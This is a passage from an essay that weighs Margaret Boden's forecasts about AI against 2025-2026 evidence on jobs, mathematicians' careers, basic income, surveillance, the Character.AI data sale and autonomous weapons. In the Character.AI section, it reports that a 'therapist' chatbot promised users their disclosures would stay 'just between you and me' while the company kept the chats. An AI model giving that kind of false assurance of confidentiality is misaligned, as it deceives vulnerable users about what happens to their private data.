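So far, AI has not displaced established professionals on a large scale, although Boden said it would. But her example of legal research was a good one. She said in 2018 that machines could already look up precedents faster and more cheaply than young lawyers, and in many cases better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a reason why such work would be automated first. AI may be a good substitute for written knowledge, which is the core of formal education, while making the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff more valuable. Firms used to hire beginners partly to do routine tasks whose results a senior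 colleague could check.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their paper cites several 2025 studies that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs, which is consistent with a fall confined to beginners.

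Controlling for how much education each occupation requires also shrinks the gap. Something other than AI could be hurting young workers in occupations that require more education, or AI's effect could fall mainly on those occupations. Neither possibility supports Boden's belief that education would give people access to the new jobs, at least for those now starting their careers.

### Mathematicians and the safety of education

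Research mathematicians are among the most highly educated workers, and in 2026 AI began to solve problems they had worked on for decades. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. Nearly all respondents replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

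These figures are rough. Brandenberger and colleagues circulated an online form through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in, and they warn readers not to treat it as rigorous data collection. The form also recorded expectations rather than outcomes, and a mathematician who leaves the university may well find a better-paid job outside it. Some of the fears were quite specific. One respondent thought that administrators might wrongly decide to buy AI for a professor at a twentieth of the cost of a postdoc.

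Other mathematicians are more hopeful. A reporter spoke to more than 20 of them in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to shift the profession away from claiming results and towards understanding, judging and explaining them. Even if society does need mathematicians for this work, universities may not pay for as many of them.

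Boden was therefore too confident about education, at least about the kind that involves mastering written knowledge. Her claim that professionals were at risk was better supported, but it conflicts with that confidence. If AI can displace lawyers and accountants, drivers who earn a degree may not be safe either.

### How people learn to handle hard cases

Boden warned in Dublin that young professionals who rely on AI might never learn to handle hard cases. She was presumably thinking of a doctor or lawyer who accepts the AI's answer in ordinary cases and so never works through enough of them to manage when the AI fails.

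A respondent to the mathematicians' survey described how this kind of learning happens. An older student needed someone to do some simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier paper to a more general case. The respondent did them, and got a first publication and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The task would not be hard for AI today, and a supervisor in a hurry could easily overlook how much it mattered to the respondent, even though the calculations may have mattered little to the subject.

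The payroll figures suggest that the same problem could arise in another way. Boden imagined beginners who had jobs but relied too heavily on AI, whereas many firms seem to have stopped hiring beginners. Each firm saves money and can hope to recruit experienced people trained elsewhere. If most firms do this, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit in ten or fifteen years.

Payroll records count jobs but don't measure skill, so they can't yet show deskilling. Boden's warning also assumes that AI will keep failing at the hard cases. If it learns to handle them reliably, the lost skill will matter less. Mathematics suggests that this could happen in some fields, but an employer who stops training people is relying on that before knowing whether it will. Etingof and Gerovitch want graduate education to rely more on discussion, oral examination and mentoring, which at least makes it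 harder for students to hand in work they don't understand.

### Who would pay for a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without a means test or a duty to work. By 2018 politicians were promoting it as a solution to unemployment caused by AI, but Boden thought it was "not at all clear" that a state could give everyone enough to live on. She could not see where the money would come from if capital kept accumulating in a few companies that didn't pay all their taxes. She also asked whether people would want such an income and vote for it, and how they would lead satisfying lives without work. She thought very nasty social disruption was possible, though she did not predict it.

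American workers' share of the national income has since reached record lows. Their pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929. A different official measure, reported in Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion that quarter.

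AI can't explain all of this, because the decline began long before ChatGPT. Hyatt (2026), in *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, lists weaker unions, the rise of China and technological change among the explanations that researchers favour. Output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It should be growing much faster if machines were already replacing workers on a huge scale.

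Whatever the cause, a falling labour share makes Boden's question about funding harder to avoid, because taxes on wages bring in less relative to the size of the economy just as more people may need support. Governments could in principle tax the income that has gone instead to the owners of companies and other capital. Boden was right to focus her doubts on whether they can collect it from large companies and their shareholders. Her question about voters is still open, and she gave no evidence on it.

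### What work gives besides money

In her Cambridge lecture *The Future of Intelligence*, Boden (2018) said that employment provides many benefits besides income. Her emphasis had shifted since 1990, when she treated the work ethic as something that would have to change.

A classic study supports her. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, almost everyone there lost their job at once. The psychologist Marie Jahoda spent many weeks with them and concluded that work also provides social contact, status and a structure for one's time, as Science Focus' *What if robots took our jobs?* explains. A basic income would not directly replace any of these. But the villagers had also lost their wages, so it is hard to tell how much of their misery came from poverty. Many retired people with a decent pension live contentedly without a job.

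Boden then made the stronger claim that working alongside AI will not contribute to wellbeing as normal employment does. She reasoned that people can't truly collaborate with a machine that has no goals of its own, presumably because collaborators must share a goal. But even if she was right, her conclusion doesn't follow for most jobs. Of the benefits Jahoda listed, only social contact depends on having a colleague with goals, and its loss is serious when AI replaces a worker's colleagues. A lorry driver who works alone all day still gets status and a timetable from the job, and a nurse who uses AI for paperwork still has patients and other nurses.

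AI can also spoil work in a way that neither Boden's argument nor Jahoda's list quite covers. One young mathematician had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had discovered. The mathematician said the results were nice and good for a CV, but "I am not proud of them". Another disliked the "maximum AI" way of doing mathematics enough to consider leaving. These are only two people, but their complaint seems to be that the machine did the part of the work they valued. The complaint would apply just as well to a machine with needs and goals of its own.

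Boden came closest to proposing a remedy when she hoped that carers would gain more respect and pay. Her 1983 paper had also discussed caring jobs, which she thought AI could least replace. These jobs offer the social contact that a basic income can't, and they don't all require a long education, so they might suit some of the people who would be shut out of data analysis. She said only that carers' respect and pay would "ideally" improve, and didn't explain how. Displaced workers competing for caring jobs would tend to push wages down. To raise wages, governments would often have to spend more on care, using the same tax revenue that Boden doubted would be available for a basic income.

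## Surveillance, privacy and military AI

Boden wrote much less about surveillance and weapons than about care robots. She mentioned both many times between 1977 and 2018, but usually in a sentence or two, and she rarely explained how the harm would happen.

### From Big Brother to a trillion little brothers

In her 1990 chapter for Kurzweil's book, Boden feared that a totalitarian state could use programs able to read text, understand speech and interpret images. Surveillance used to be limited by the labour it required, and software that understands speech removes that limit. A secret police force could easily tap a phone, but somebody then had to listen. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million people, and even they could follow only a fraction of what people said.

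By 2017 Boden was also worried about companies. In her Robohub essay she described a world in which gadgets, home appliances, wearable devices and public sensors send out messages around the clock. She wrote that Big Brother won't be watching you, but "a trillion little brothers might be". She added that governments and multinational corporations were gaining easier access to large collections of personal data.

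A totalitarian state watches people to control them, and they know whom to fear. A thermostat maker, by contrast, has only a narrow interest in its customers, who have agreed to the data collection, at least by ticking a box. The danger arises when somebody combines records from different companies. A thermostat can show when a house is empty, and a phone can show where its owner went. Whoever holds both records knows more than either company set out to learn, and the customer may never find out who has them.

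### A care robot that records day and night

Boden helped draft the Principles of Robotics in 2010. Under the second principle, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and people should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy.

Boden and colleagues illustrated the rule with a robot that looks after a vulnerable person, collects information about them 24 hours a day and sends it to hospitals. They accepted that this could be medically useful, but said designers would have to balance the benefit against the person's right to privacy and to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. They proposed keeping the data only for a limited time, and suggested off-switches as one way to build respect for such rights into the design.

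An off-switch is least useful to the people who most need monitoring. Someone with dementia may forget what the switch is for, and a robot that is off when its owner falls can't call for help. A relative or a care home would often control the switch, and they may value safety more than the person's privacy.

Bryson (2016), who helped write the rules, warned in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that a household robot can hear conversations and learn the family's routines. People may come to treat it as a pet or a trusted relative and forget that it can send everything it hears to a server, which somebody might hack. So the attachment that worried Boden for other reasons is also a risk to privacy.

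### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a service where people talk to user-created AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company held each chat with the user's profile and IP address, and had given risk scores to users it flagged.

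Character.AI had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that when two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it promised that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed days earlier, made the first bid for the platform. It offered $10 million on condition that the court allow the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other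 sensitive data.

At the states' urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the ombudsman dropped an objection to the bidder after it was disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. Adults' data will move with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Adults who learn of the transfer in time and object to it can delete their accounts before the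 planned closing at the end of the month.

The attorneys general therefore got much of what they wanted for children and less for adults. Nobody has shown that the buyer intends to misuse the chats, and the company says it will keep up existing privacy standards. But users confided in one company and will end up with another that they did not choose. The time limit in the second principle would have protected them better than a promise, because a bankrupt company can't sell chats it has already deleted. (Many users would have disliked losing their histories, which is one reason companies keep them.)

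In this case, people volunteered their secrets because the software behaved like a confidant. That doesn't quite fit either kind of surveillance Boden described, since neither a state nor an appliance was spying on them. Boden listed computer companions and loss of privacy as separate dangers, but a companion that people trust can collect information that an appliance such as a thermostat can't.

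### A state that records a population's calls

States have also come closer to what Boden feared in 1990. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been using Microsoft's cloud servers to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In March they had reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted conversations in Arabic.

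Microsoft investigated the August report. In September it said it had found evidence for parts of it, and it cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services the Israeli defence ministry had been using. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by then.

Boden imagined a totalitarian state, whereas Israel has an elected government, although the Palestinians in those territories cannot vote in its elections. The case also suggests that Big Brother and the little brothers are less separate than her joke implies, since the agency rented its storage from a company. The company could refuse further business, but that would not undo the surveillance.

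### Software that must not fail

Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Boden's warnings about military AI began with the reliability of software. In 1990 she cited David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned in 1985 from an official panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Parnas thought no one could make the software reliable enough for a task in which one failure would be disastrous. Programmers normally find and correct mistakes by using a program, but nobody could test this one under realistic conditions, and a nuclear war would be over before anyone could correct the mistakes it revealed.

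A much smaller missile defence system soon provided an example. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second, which binary can't represent exactly, and it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After 100 hours of continuous running the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Engineers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

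Parnas's argument applies less well to a single small drone than to thousands of drones running the same software. Armies already accept that some shells will miss or fail to explode, and one faulty drone might do no more damage than a faulty shell. But thousands of drones with the same software could all make the same mistake before anyone noticed, and an enemy would look for ways to cause such mistakes.

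### The case for weapons that choose their targets

Boden told O'Connell in 2017 that she was worried about weapons that both find targets and decide to destroy them. In her essay that year she wrote that automated weapons might "eventually" be able to select their own targets, though some had done so for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced in 1980 to defend ships, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without further orders. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it picks up an enemy radar signal and then dives into the source.

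These examples also show why armed forces want such weapons. A sailor may have only seconds to react to a missile. Remotely piloted drones need a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam those links, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to reach its target. Needing a pilot for every drone also limits how many a force can use at once. And if one side has weapons that react in a fraction of a second, the other will be reluctant to wait for a human decision.

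The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has also made a moral case for armed robots. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has none of these motives and need not shoot first to save itself, so Arkin argues that it might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. His argument relies on machines having no needs of their own, which is also why Boden distrusted them as carers.

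The argument is strong for ships and missiles, because few civilians are in the air just above a warship, but it is weaker for towns. The laws of war protect a fighter who is surrendering, and they may protect a farmer who carries a rifle. Telling these people from active combatants requires the sense of relevance that Boden considered very difficult for AI. AI has improved greatly since she said this, but an army would need evidence that it can make the distinction when people are hiding, wounded or trying to deceive it.

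### What the national-security exception leaves

In the first of the Principles of Robotics, Boden and colleagues said that nobody should design a robot wholly or mainly to kill or injure people, except for national security. That exception covers nearly all the weapons Boden warned about. Bryson explains that most of the group had pacifist leanings and wanted a simple ban. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and others persuaded the group that the principles would lose their influence if they opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. She adds that Britain was the world's sixth-largest arms dealer in 2014.

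Bryson thinks the rule still matters because it keeps robot weapons out of civil society. She includes policing, because officers may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves, for instance with built-in tasers against thieves.

The exception appears only in the first rule, so the second still applies to military robots. People would have to operate an autonomous weapon within existing law, presumably including the laws of war, and a human would be responsible for whatever it did. This is a meaningful restriction, but the rules are voluntary and the phrase "as far as is practicable" gives armies considerable discretion.

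### Restraint, Geneva and the Pentagon

In 2018 Boden said that countries might be as restrained with military AI as the United States and the Soviet Union had been with nuclear weapons. She doubted that other nations, armed groups or "crazy individuals" would show the same restraint. She had good reason to doubt it, because anyone can buy a small drone and copy software, while few can make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires.

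Boden probably gave the great powers too much credit. They held back from nuclear war because each expected the other to destroy it in return, and nobody expects an autonomous drone to provoke that response.

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, parties to the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not agree that its rules would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries tried and failed to start negotiations on firmer rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

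Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It will bring together the drone and robot programmes of the different services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). It is scheduled to start late in 2027, before the Geneva text is due. Two months after the announcement, officials issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many military drones still have human pilots, so creating the command does not in itself mean letting machines choose whom to kill.

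Even a binding treaty would do little to stop the individuals Boden mentioned, who could adapt an ordinary commercial drone. According to the commentary on the first principle, a creative user could probably use any robot for violence. Governments would have to rely on the methods they use against home-made bombs, such as controls on explosives and ordinary police work.
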